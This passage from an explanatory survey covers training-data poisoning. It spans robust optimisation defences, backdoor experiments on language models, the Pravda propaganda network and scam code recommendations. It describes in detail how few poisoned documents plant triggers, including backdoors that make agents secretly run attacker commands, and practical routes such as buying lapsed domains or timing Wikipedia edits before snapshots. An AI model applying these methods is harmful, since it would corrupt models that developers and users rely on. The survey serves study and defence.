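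Their attacker can inspect the clean data and replace a share ε of the records with anything. Their algorithm repeatedly needs an average calculated from the records, and it uses a kind designed to withstand outliers. It also penalises large weights in the model, which protects against changed conditions. They prove that the result comes within an error proportional to √ε of the best achievable worst-case cost. Reducing the poisoned share from 1% to 0.01%, a hundredfold cut, therefore reduces the bound only tenfold. If the number of poisoned records stays fixed, the bound shrinks as the dataset grows.

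The guarantee holds only if the model bases its output on a weighted sum of the inputs and its loss is convex and rises no faster than in proportion to the error, which excludes squared error. The stock-ordering cost qualifies if the order is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as temperature and price. The clean inputs must also have a limited spread, and the owner must specify ε. The number of records needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs divided by ε, so a smaller poison share gives a better guarantee but requires more data. The penalty also has a drawback, which is that it makes the model respond less to its inputs even if conditions never change.

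The two approaches differ mostly in what they assume about the clean data. Bennouna and Van Parys say that identifying outliers is sound only if something is known about the genuine records, such as a limit on their variance. They make no such assumption, but Li and colleagues do. Li and colleagues' approach seems better for the fish wholesaler, who knows that daily demand has never come close to 100 tonnes. For an insurer whose most expensive claims are rare and genuine, reducing the influence of extreme records could be a serious mistake.

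### Spreading the decision

Caunhye and colleagues focus on how optimisation programs jump between extreme solutions. Suppose a firm sends ten tonnes of goods by the cheaper of two routes, which cost £10 and £10.50 a tonne. It estimates the first route's price from 1,000 past invoices, and an attacker adds ten false ones at £70 a tonne. The estimate rises to about £10.59, so the program moves the whole shipment to the second route and the firm pays £105 instead of £100. Higher false prices would not increase the firm's bill further, because the second route would still cost £10.50 a tonne.

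Caunhye and colleagues assume that the forecast costs may be wrong by up to a total amount λ, and choose the decision w that minimises

forecast cost + λ × (size of w).

With two routes carrying a and b tonnes, the size can be measured as √(a² + b²), which is smallest when they carry equal amounts. If λ is £3 a tonne, the firm sends about 5.6 tonnes by the cheaper route when the data are clean and 4.9 tonnes after the poisoning. With poisoned data, it pays about £102.60 instead of £105. But with clean data it pays about £102.20, which is £2.20 more than necessary on every shipment.

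They trained the forecast to suit this cautious decision rule and tested the method on an artificial network with 10 junctions and 30 links. As the training set grew from 20 to 300 records, the loss of two competing methods fluctuated sharply, while the new method's loss settled between 3 and 5 with 80 or more records. The new method's loss was also lower, but that comparison is less informative than it looks because its loss is measured against the best cautious decision, which is an easier standard than the best decision overall.

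The proposal has also not yet been tested as a defence against poisoning. In the main test of corrupted data, Caunhye and colleagues trained the models on clean records and corrupted the inputs afterwards. Poisoned training records could change the forecasting model itself and push its cost estimates further from the truth than λ allows. The owner would have to choose λ without knowing how far the attacker had moved the estimates.

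## How few poisoned examples can corrupt a large neural network?

A language model, the kind of neural network behind a chatbot, learns from far more records than the clustering and regression systems above. In the first stage, pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers use smaller sets of chosen examples to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Large models have billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

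Much pretraining text comes from the public web, where outsiders can add to it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines one such route, website comment sections. For backdoors, experiments since 2025 suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

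### Why clean data barely weaken a backdoor

Suppose a simple model predicts the next word by counting which words followed the same phrase in its training text. "The capital of France is" appears 100,000 times, always followed by "Paris", and an attacker adds 250 documents in which "Berlin" follows it. The model gives Berlin a probability of about 0.25%. With ten times as much clean text, that falls to 0.025%. To make Berlin as likely as Paris, the attacker has to add as many examples as there are clean ones.

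Suppose the attacker's 250 documents contain an invented word followed by gibberish. The word appears nowhere else in the training data, so gibberish follows it every time. Adding a billion clean documents would not change that, because none of them would contain the word.

A neural network adjusts its parameters slightly after each batch of text instead of keeping counts like these, so one poisoned document usually has too little effect to establish the link between the trigger and gibberish. Clean text still does little to weaken that link, because the backdoor adds almost nothing to the loss on clean data.

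An experiment with DNA shows how poisoning can fail when clean data do oppose the link between a trigger and its intended output. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) trained two models to continue DNA sequences and tried to make them produce a fixed, meaningless sequence after a trigger. One trigger, the TATA box, is a short sequence that occurs naturally in many genes. It worked in a model that reads DNA one letter at a time, but never in one that reads six letters at a time. The trigger's last six-letter piece is among the most common in the second model's training data, so that model had many clean examples of what normally comes next. Two other triggers worked in both models.

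None of these DNA backdoors had a detectable effect until the share of poisoned examples reached about 0.35%. By the time it reached 1%, the backdoors that worked did so more than 90% of the time. However, the number of poisoned examples and their share rose together during each run, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues separated the two in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest model's dataset therefore had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest's. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

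The researchers put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing each token from 50 equally likely options. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, since the text was then noticeably worse.

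The table shows the results with 250 poisoned documents. The perplexity figures are approximate readings from charts published by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison share | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
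| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

For the largest model, the poison amounted to 420,000 tokens, or about one in 620,000. With 500 documents, all four models ended with a rise of about 355 to 460. The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents.

### Why the count predicted success

These results alone don't rule out that the share of poisoned data matters, because larger models might learn more from each document, making up for the extra clean text. The runs with half and twice the usual text help to settle this, because they change the amount of clean data without changing the model's size. The 600-million-parameter models began producing gibberish after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the full dataset had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens.

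The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents in the 250-document and 500-document runs, even though the poison share at any given model size was twice as high in the 500-document runs. If the share determined success, the backdoor should have appeared after fewer documents in those runs. For the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, it appeared after between about 100 and 125 documents, so the largest models may need slightly fewer than the smallest.

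Souly and colleagues then tested a different backdoor on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

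The researchers also took copies of the model saved about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and near the end, and trained them on ten batches containing only poisoned examples. All three copies learned the backdoor after about four batches, although the last had already been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

Four batches contain about 4,100 examples, far more than 250, so the number needed varies between settings. The high concentration of poison may be part of the reason, because the model makes only one adjustment per batch, however many poisoned examples the batch contains. In tests that varied the concentration, more concentrated poison was less effective per example. Souly and colleagues suggest that corrupting a model takes a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data, but they haven't confirmed this.

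### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a particular skill or manner. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

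They found much the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size to make it switch to German in more than 80% of tests with the trigger. Those examples made up 5–9% of the smallest dataset, but only 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

The formula they fitted to these results is

success rate = (2/n)^(bᵖ),

where n is the size of the dataset, p is the number of poisoned examples, and b is about 0.9. According to this formula, making the dataset 100 times as large, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas might fit equally well, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

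The training settings sometimes mattered more than the amount of clean data. With GPT-3.5-turbo and 1,000 training examples, making each adjustment to the parameters 16 times as large cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. For the Llama model, the effect also depended on when the poison appeared, and was strongest when it was spread throughout training. Poison at the beginning was mostly ineffective, because the later clean examples largely removed the backdoor. Poison at the end worked if there were at least 100 poisoned examples, but not when the adjustments became smaller during training, as is common.

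### Why the count may not stay constant

Backdoors also fade when training continues on clean text. After the German backdoor was working almost every time in Pythia, Souly and colleagues trained the model on at least 1,700 more batches of clean text, about 3.6 billion tokens. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had delivered the poison, even among backdoors that had worked equally well at first. In the Llama model, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poison reduced the success rate to almost zero.

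If backdoors fade as a model trains on clean text, the number of poisoned documents needed can't stay constant indefinitely as training runs get longer, unless something else compensates. Suppose each poisoned document adds one unit of strength to a backdoor, and every trillion tokens of clean text halves that strength. If an attacker spreads 250 poisoned documents evenly through the training data, the final strength is about 249 units in a run of 12 billion tokens and 229 in a run of 260 billion, a difference an experiment could easily miss. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, it is only about 36 units.

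These figures are invented, and a larger model might learn enough from each document to offset the fading. But they show why results from runs of up to 260 billion tokens, where the number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant, are weak evidence about a run 40 times as long.

### What the experiment left open

In 2024, Zhang and others assumed that an attacker could control 0.1% of the pretraining text. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times what Souly and colleagues used. Zhang and others also trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so they could not test whether larger datasets dilute the poison. In 2023, Wan and others showed that as few as 100 poisoned examples could make a language model treat chosen phrases as negative, but they added the poison after pretraining, while teaching the model to follow instructions.

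Souly and colleagues chose to study gibberish and language switching, which are simple, low-stakes behaviours, because they are easy to measure during pretraining. Compliance with harmful requests, for example, is hard to judge before safety training has taught a model to refuse them. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass a model's safeguards. It also says nobody knows whether the pattern holds for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

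*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly objects that the experiment does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex behaviour such as stealing data. This seems right, because stealing data requires a model to carry out a series of correct steps, while producing gibberish does not.

### Poisoning models that can act

The best evidence so far on harmful actions comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make agents, which are models that can operate other software, run a program chosen by the attacker. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then gave them full, clean post-training.

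The trigger was either a rare string of characters inserted into an unrelated task or an ordinary-looking file location that contained a particular company's name. The table shows how often the finished agents ran the attacker's command, averaged over three training runs. The first figure in each cell is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, and the second is the success rate for a single attempt.

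| Parameters | Ordinary file location | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% / 0.7% | 2.1% / 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% / 10.9% | 4.0% / 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% / 50.9% | 10.5% / 1.8% |

Without the trigger, the finished agents almost never produced the command, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard ability tests. However, results varied greatly between runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the first figure ranged from 24% to 84%.

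The rare trigger did worse, possibly because the test requests differed. Those with a file location asked for help setting up software, which often involves downloading and running a program, while those with the rare string asked for unrelated tasks. It is probably easier to get a model to take a bad version of a normal step than to do something out of place. The rare string may also have had little advantage from its rarity, because the file locations were probably rare in the clean web text too, leaving little to counteract the backdoor in either case.

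The wording of the poison mattered even more. Some documents stated the link between trigger and command as fact, and others imitated conversations in which an agent ran the command. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, the statements produced the 92.7% success rate in the table, while the conversations produced 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training can easily overwrite a pattern of replies, but is less likely to correct false information that the model has learned and can use later.

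### When 250 documents were not enough

The 0.1% share is far more poison than Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts, again using factual documents. In these tests, they trained each model on about 25 tokens of text per parameter. The table shows the results for the rare trigger after post-training, with 32 attempts per request.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
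|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

With the ordinary trigger, 250 documents also failed at all three sizes.

The comparison with Souly and colleagues is not exact, because these documents were much shorter. The reported shares imply an average of about 200 tokens per document, compared with 1,680 in the earlier study. But 2,500 of them still had almost no effect, even though they contained about 500,000 tokens in total, more than the 420,000 that had been enough to produce gibberish in the earlier study.

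The last row also fits poorly with the idea of a constant count, because the same 50,000 documents were far more effective in the middle-sized model than in the other two. Each figure comes from a single training run, though, so chance may explain much of the difference. Hu and colleagues describe the backdoor as persisting at the smallest doses, but a 1.4% success rate means that it worked for about 14 of 1,000 requests, even with 32 attempts at each.

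Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that some behaviours need many more poisoned examples than others. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 runs that fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to secretly use other software after a trigger, with varying amounts of poisoned and clean data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached the required 90% success rate, and success became common only from about 1,000. With 750 poisoned examples, success was uncommon even when they made up 49% of the data.

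This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the amount of clean data in these runs varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. The clean examples also kept the behaviour tied to the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered them, the model tended to misbehave without the trigger, which made the backdoor easier to notice.

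### Do larger models need less poison?

Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often in larger models when the text and the share of poisoned data stayed the same. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar trend in a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, training a small set of extra parameters and leaving the original model unchanged. With five poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 96% of the time in a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three runs, but 25% of the time in a single run with a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

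Simple backdoors also work in models somewhat larger than those Souly and colleagues trained. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a set of English and French language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining to make the models switch languages. It reports success rates above 89% at 1.5 billion parameters and above 98% at 8 billion and 24 billion. The experiment was not designed to find the smallest effective amount of poisoned data, so it doesn't show whether a fixed number of documents is enough at every model size.

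*ToxScreen* (2026) tested several kinds of backdoor in a wider range of models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and found no consistent relationship between a model's size and how vulnerable it was. Triggers that made models misclassify text worked well in most of them, including the largest, but succeeded only 2–15% of the time in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. That model was, however, among the most vulnerable to backdoors that made models answer requests they should refuse. Backdoors meant to control the sentiment of a model's answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters, but failed at 7 billion and 70 billion.

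These models came from different families, so their original training may matter as much as their size. The cleaner comparisons suggest that larger models are easier to poison, but they only include models of up to 13 billion parameters. No experiment here tested a fixed number of poisoned pretraining documents on a model of 70 billion parameters or more.

### Whether backdoors survive later training

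A backdoor planted during pretraining matters less if post-training removes it. In post-training, developers may first train the model on examples of good answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is better, and finally by rewarding it for completing tasks correctly. Hu and colleagues used all three stages. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary trigger's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third.

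Souly and colleagues got a very different result. As a stand-in for safety training, they trained their poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, which reduced the success rate of the German backdoor almost to zero. For GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, 100 such examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. These results suggest that backdoors may not survive post-training, although Hu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that they do.

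The two results may be compatible. Souly and colleagues' later examples directly countered the planted behaviour by training the model to answer in English when German might have seemed natural. Hu and colleagues' examples trained the agent to use software and be helpful, but didn't show it what to do when it met the trigger. Post-training, like clean pretraining text, may therefore leave a backdoor in place because nothing in it contradicts the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't easily write the examples that would remove it.

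Earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive post-training was also mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and others found that backdoors that produce gibberish survived, but those that bypass safety rules mostly did not. Hubinger and others reported in 2024 that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but their team had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, not in the pretraining data.

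Later training can also weaken a backdoor. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), researchers poisoned a 3-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data, then trained the model on 10,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematical reasoning. The attack then worked less often, but still succeeded more than half the time, and the model got worse at the tasks its owner wanted it to do.

### False facts without a trigger

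An attacker who wants a model to repeat a falsehood to everyone does not need a trigger, but usually has to compete with clean documents on the same subject. Even so, a small share of poisoned data can sometimes have an effect. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and others replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation. Koilakos and colleagues report that the resulting models repeated clinical errors more often than clean models, but performed just as well on standard tests.

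That study measured harm as an increase in the rate of harmful medical statements, which is much easier to achieve than making a model give a false answer every time. The poison's share of the whole dataset may also understate its influence, because its effect depends mainly on how much clean text there is on the same subject, as with false records about a rare disease.

Alber and others also tested screening the model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) reports that the screen caught 91.9% of harmful content and had an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of warnings that are correct. Together, the two figures imply that roughly one in five warnings concerned harmless content.

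Larger amounts of poisoned data can override even well-known facts that a model has learned. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight existing models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on false statements about capital cities, such as that Berlin is the capital of France. After 1,000 statements per fact, the models rated the false capital as more likely than the true one in 96–100% of direct tests. Because the false statements came after the original training, they weren't mixed in with all the clean documents, as they would be in pretraining, where those documents could weaken their effect.

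The false facts had much less influence on choices. Tian and Rizoiu also used the models' answers to yes-or-no questions to pick a country's capital from eight cities. The false capital was picked only 2–14 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. Further training on the truth restored the direct answers but did not fully correct the choices. A developer who checks only whether a model can state a fact correctly could therefore miss some of the damage.

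Tian and Rizoiu found something similar with real misinformation about Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. 183 people had faced legal action over the fires, but police had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting one. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on 100 passages based on the false posts, which made up 1.76% of the training tokens. The model then mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. It often repeated the story of mass arrests even when it didn't give the false number.

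### General damage still depends on the share

An attacker who wants to make a language model worse at everything faces the same problem as one who attacks a regression model with limited values, because the clean data pull against the damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares of corrupted text and measured the rise in their perplexity on clean text. The rise was approximately

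C × eᵃ,

where e is the poison share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained.

In the simplest theory, a is 2. The poison shifts the model's parameters in proportion to its share of the data, and near the bottom of a smooth, bowl-shaped loss, the added error grows with the square of that shift. Cutting the poison share from 1% to 0.1% would then reduce the damage a hundredfold. Halder and colleagues found that the real exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They suggest that rare but informative examples may explain why the simple theory fails, but for real language models this is a hypothesis. As long as a is positive, a fixed number of corrupted documents does less general damage as the clean dataset grows.

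## How can bad records enter a very large dataset, and has it happened?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers put the poisoned records into the training data themselves. An outsider normally has to publish or submit a record and hope that someone collects it, no filter removes it and a model learns from it. Several groups have tried this or say they are trying it, but there is much less evidence that any has changed a commercial model.

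### From the source to the training run

Many language models learn partly from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies roughly two billion web pages a month. Dataset builders remove duplicates and low-quality pages from the archive, and model developers usually filter the text again before training. Outsiders can add text only before the pages are copied, by writing on their own websites, in comment sections or on sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia.

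Whether a propaganda site's text gets into a dataset depends partly on luck. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes a pro-China network called Glassbridge, whose sites load their articles with JavaScript. Common Crawl's software doesn't run JavaScript, so the archived pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text. A Russian propaganda site, Reliable Russian News, did get nearly 10,000 pages into Common Crawl's archive in 2023. DFRLab gave a large Meta model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening sentences of articles from the site, but the model could not continue them as written. Meta's filters may have removed the pages, although a model can also learn from a text without being able to recite it.

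Large image datasets often contain only links and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Whoever controls a linked web address at the time of download decides what picture the user gets. Models that write computer code can be trained on programs, and instructions for using them, that outsiders publish on sites such as GitHub. Criminals can also submit their own programs to malware-sharing services.

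An organisation's own records are harder for strangers to reach, but customers and suppliers add to them through ordinary transactions. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* warns that a malicious insider could also invent or delete records. These datasets are much smaller than a web archive, so the same number of poisoned records makes up a larger share.

### Links that change and edits that last

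*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two weaknesses that would let an outsider reliably get poisoned records into a particular dataset.

The first affects datasets made of links to pictures. The dataset's builder may have checked a picture when adding the link, but the picture can change afterwards. Website owners rent their domain names, and if an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name. From then on, everyone who downloads the dataset gets whatever pictures the new owner supplies at those links.

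Carlini and colleagues estimated that, for each of ten datasets, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images by buying lapsed domains for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a collection of about 408 million links, that is roughly 40,000 images. With $1,000, the attacker could control at least 0.05% of that collection, or about 200,000 images. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, and $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.6% of a small collection of celebrity photographs. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for less than $1,000, because its builders had taken nearly a year to collect the links and some domains had lapsed by then.

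The attack only affects people who download the pictures after the domain changes hands. To find out how many people were still downloading them, the researchers bought lapsed domains from each dataset and recorded the requests. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but they sent error messages instead of pictures.

The researchers also tested whether so few images would matter, using their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on the result. An attacker can't change the captions, so they replaced images whose captions already suited the attack. This targeted attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture as they intended in 60% of tests. In a second targeted attack, also with 1,000 images, they made a filter for explicit content flag a chosen picture more than 90% of the time.

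The second weakness affects datasets built from scheduled copies of a site that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on copies of the encyclopedia that come out twice a month. If someone adds a falsehood to an article and the copying process reaches it before an editor does, the falsehood stays in that copy permanently. The process follows a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time an edit to be copied before it is removed.

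Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from records of past edits that the English copy of Wikipedia would capture at least 6.5% of well-timed false edits. For other languages, the figure ranged from about 1% to 25%, with a median of 8.2%. These figures estimate how often a single edit would succeed, not how much of Wikipedia one person could corrupt. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive users, so an attempt to alter every article would soon fail, but someone who wanted to alter a few articles could try again with each new copy.

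The researchers told the datasets' maintainers what they had found before publishing. Six of the ten datasets now come with hashes, digital fingerprints that show whether a file has changed, and the most popular download tool can check them. But three large datasets that came out after the study first appeared had no such protection. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the second weakness, but Carlini and colleagues don't mention any change to Wikimedia's copying process.

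They also looked for signs that someone had already used the first attack. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one domain where both the owner and the pictures had changed, but the new owner was only showing advertisements. They checked several thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious.

### Harmful images that nobody had removed

The builders of these datasets often checked very little. Researchers found racist slurs and images of rape in LAION-400M. LAION-5B, a later dataset from the same organisation, contains links to about five billion images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that more than 1,000 of these links led to confirmed images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew the dataset.

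This wasn't data poisoning, because there is no sign that anyone put the material there to change a model. But the links had been public for more than a year, and if illegal images could go unnoticed for that long, a thousand ordinary-looking pictures chosen to mislead a model probably would have too.

### Poisoning as protest

Some people want to poison models because they object to how companies collect data, or to AI itself. Artists can use Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, to alter their pictures before posting them online. A person sees almost no difference, but a model that trains on enough of the altered pictures should learn to make mistakes such as drawing a cat when asked for a dog. The captions can stay accurate, so checking them doesn't reveal the change. There seems to be no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a commercial image generator.

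Poison Fountain launched in January 2026. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* reports that the project asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to corrupted data. Futurism reports that the project's members work for major US AI companies, but that claim comes from one anonymous source.

Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* notes that Poison Fountain was inspired by the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. That finding offers little support for the plan, because the project is meant to make models worse in general, and the share of poisoned data matters for that. Even 0.1% of one month's Common Crawl would be about two million pages, and the developers' filters would have to miss them.

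Others in the 2026 protest movement talk about flooding the web with misleading AI-generated text. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that the large AI companies the protesters oppose would be hard to harm this way because they clean their data. It argues that the danger is greater for hospitals, banks and government agencies, whose models may rely on narrower datasets with fewer security checks.

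### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison large language models (LLMs) at scale is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. So much output for so few readers suggests that people may not be the main audience. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, called the tactic "LLM grooming" but described influencing chatbots only as the network's potential intent.

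The articles have reached at least one important source of training data, Common Crawl. DFRLab found only 37 pages from the network's English-language site there in November 2024, but about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a list of its pages, which makes them easy to collect. DFRLab concludes that this material will almost certainly skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy.

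The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on data collected before most of the articles were published, so DFRLab could not use it to test their effect. DFRLab did find that the model, when given the first sentence of a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT, could reproduce the article almost word for word. The article contained false claims about US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times that year. The text was therefore almost certainly in the training data, but this does not show that the model would present the claims as true when answering a question.

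DFRLab also cites the 250-document experiment as a reason for concern, but that experiment tested a backdoor, whereas a false claim about the war in Ukraine has to compete with accurate reporting. The risk is greater on obscure subjects, where the network might supply most of the available text.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports extra filtering of Russian-language text on subjects where Russian law suppresses dissenting views. It cites the Pravda network as one reason.

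### Did the chatbot learn the claim or look it up?

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the Pravda network's false claims in about a third of their answers. The chatbots could have learned these claims from poisoned training data, as many people concluded, or found them by searching the web while answering. Repeating a search result doesn't change the model, and the developer can stop it by blocking the website.

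News coverage often confused training data with data that chatbots retrieve when answering. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline but quotes a NewsGuard statement about the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests search.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* reports a small audit in April 2025 that found much less repetition. Researchers in Britain and Switzerland asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each one several times. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. The chatbots cited the network's websites in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the links to support a falsehood. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions and for counting some answers that had warned readers about the claim. The two studies used different questions,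 so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

Almost all the citations came in answers to very specific questions that reliable news sources hadn't covered. The researchers conclude that the chatbots found the network's pages because there was little else to find, and that successful poisoning would have produced citations across a wider range of questions. The first conclusion is convincing, since a link to a current page usually comes from a search. The second is weaker because poisoned training data would also have the most effect on obscure subjects, so the pattern can't rule out some influence from training.

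Speed is often a better clue to whether a chatbot learned a claim in training or found it through live search. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Live search almost certainly explains this, despite the post's title, because companies take far longer than a day to collect data, train a new model and release it. Asking the same question with web search switched off would be a stronger test.

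### State media in the training data

There is better evidence that government-controlled news affects models through training. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found 118 million copies of state-media articles in FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl. Its definition of state media includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. Among English state-media pages, the share from outlets under state editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

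State media as a whole fell from 0.36% of all English pages to 0.19%, so pages from controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% of the total to 0.18%. Their share of state media pages jumped to 93% mostly after 2024, when many independent publishers began to block crawlers. Controlled outlets make up a much larger share of the text in some other languages. State media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, and more than half of those come from controlled outlets, which therefore account for about a tenth of all the Uyghur text.

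In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained existing models further on Chinese state-coordinated media and found that the models' output became more favourable to the Chinese government. They also found that commercial chatbots gave more positive responses about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English.

The first test shows the text can change a model. The second is consistent with this, but chatbots may answer differently in different languages for other reasons, including how companies train them to answer political questions. The commercial tests date from 2023 and 2024. One of the researchers, Solomon Messing, has since reported that newer models complete phrases from state media more often than the older ones, which suggests they have memorised more of it.

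Governments have long used such outlets to influence people, and most of these articles were probably written for human readers. They count as data poisoning only if someone published them to change a model. Their effect on the model would be the same whatever the intent, so a developer who looks only for deliberate attacks could miss them.

### Scam addresses in computer code

The strongest evidence that criminals' material has affected commercial models comes from computer code. In November 2024, a man asked ChatGPT for a program to buy a cryptocurrency. The program sent his digital wallet's secret key to a scam website, and he lost about $2,500 within 30 minutes. *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scammers had posted false instructions for using their service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites that programmers trust.

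To see whether this was an isolated case, Chen and colleagues used language models to write programming requests that matched what known scam websites claimed to offer. They gave more than 265,000 of these requests to four commercial models without web search. On average, 4.2% of the programs the models wrote contained a malicious web address.

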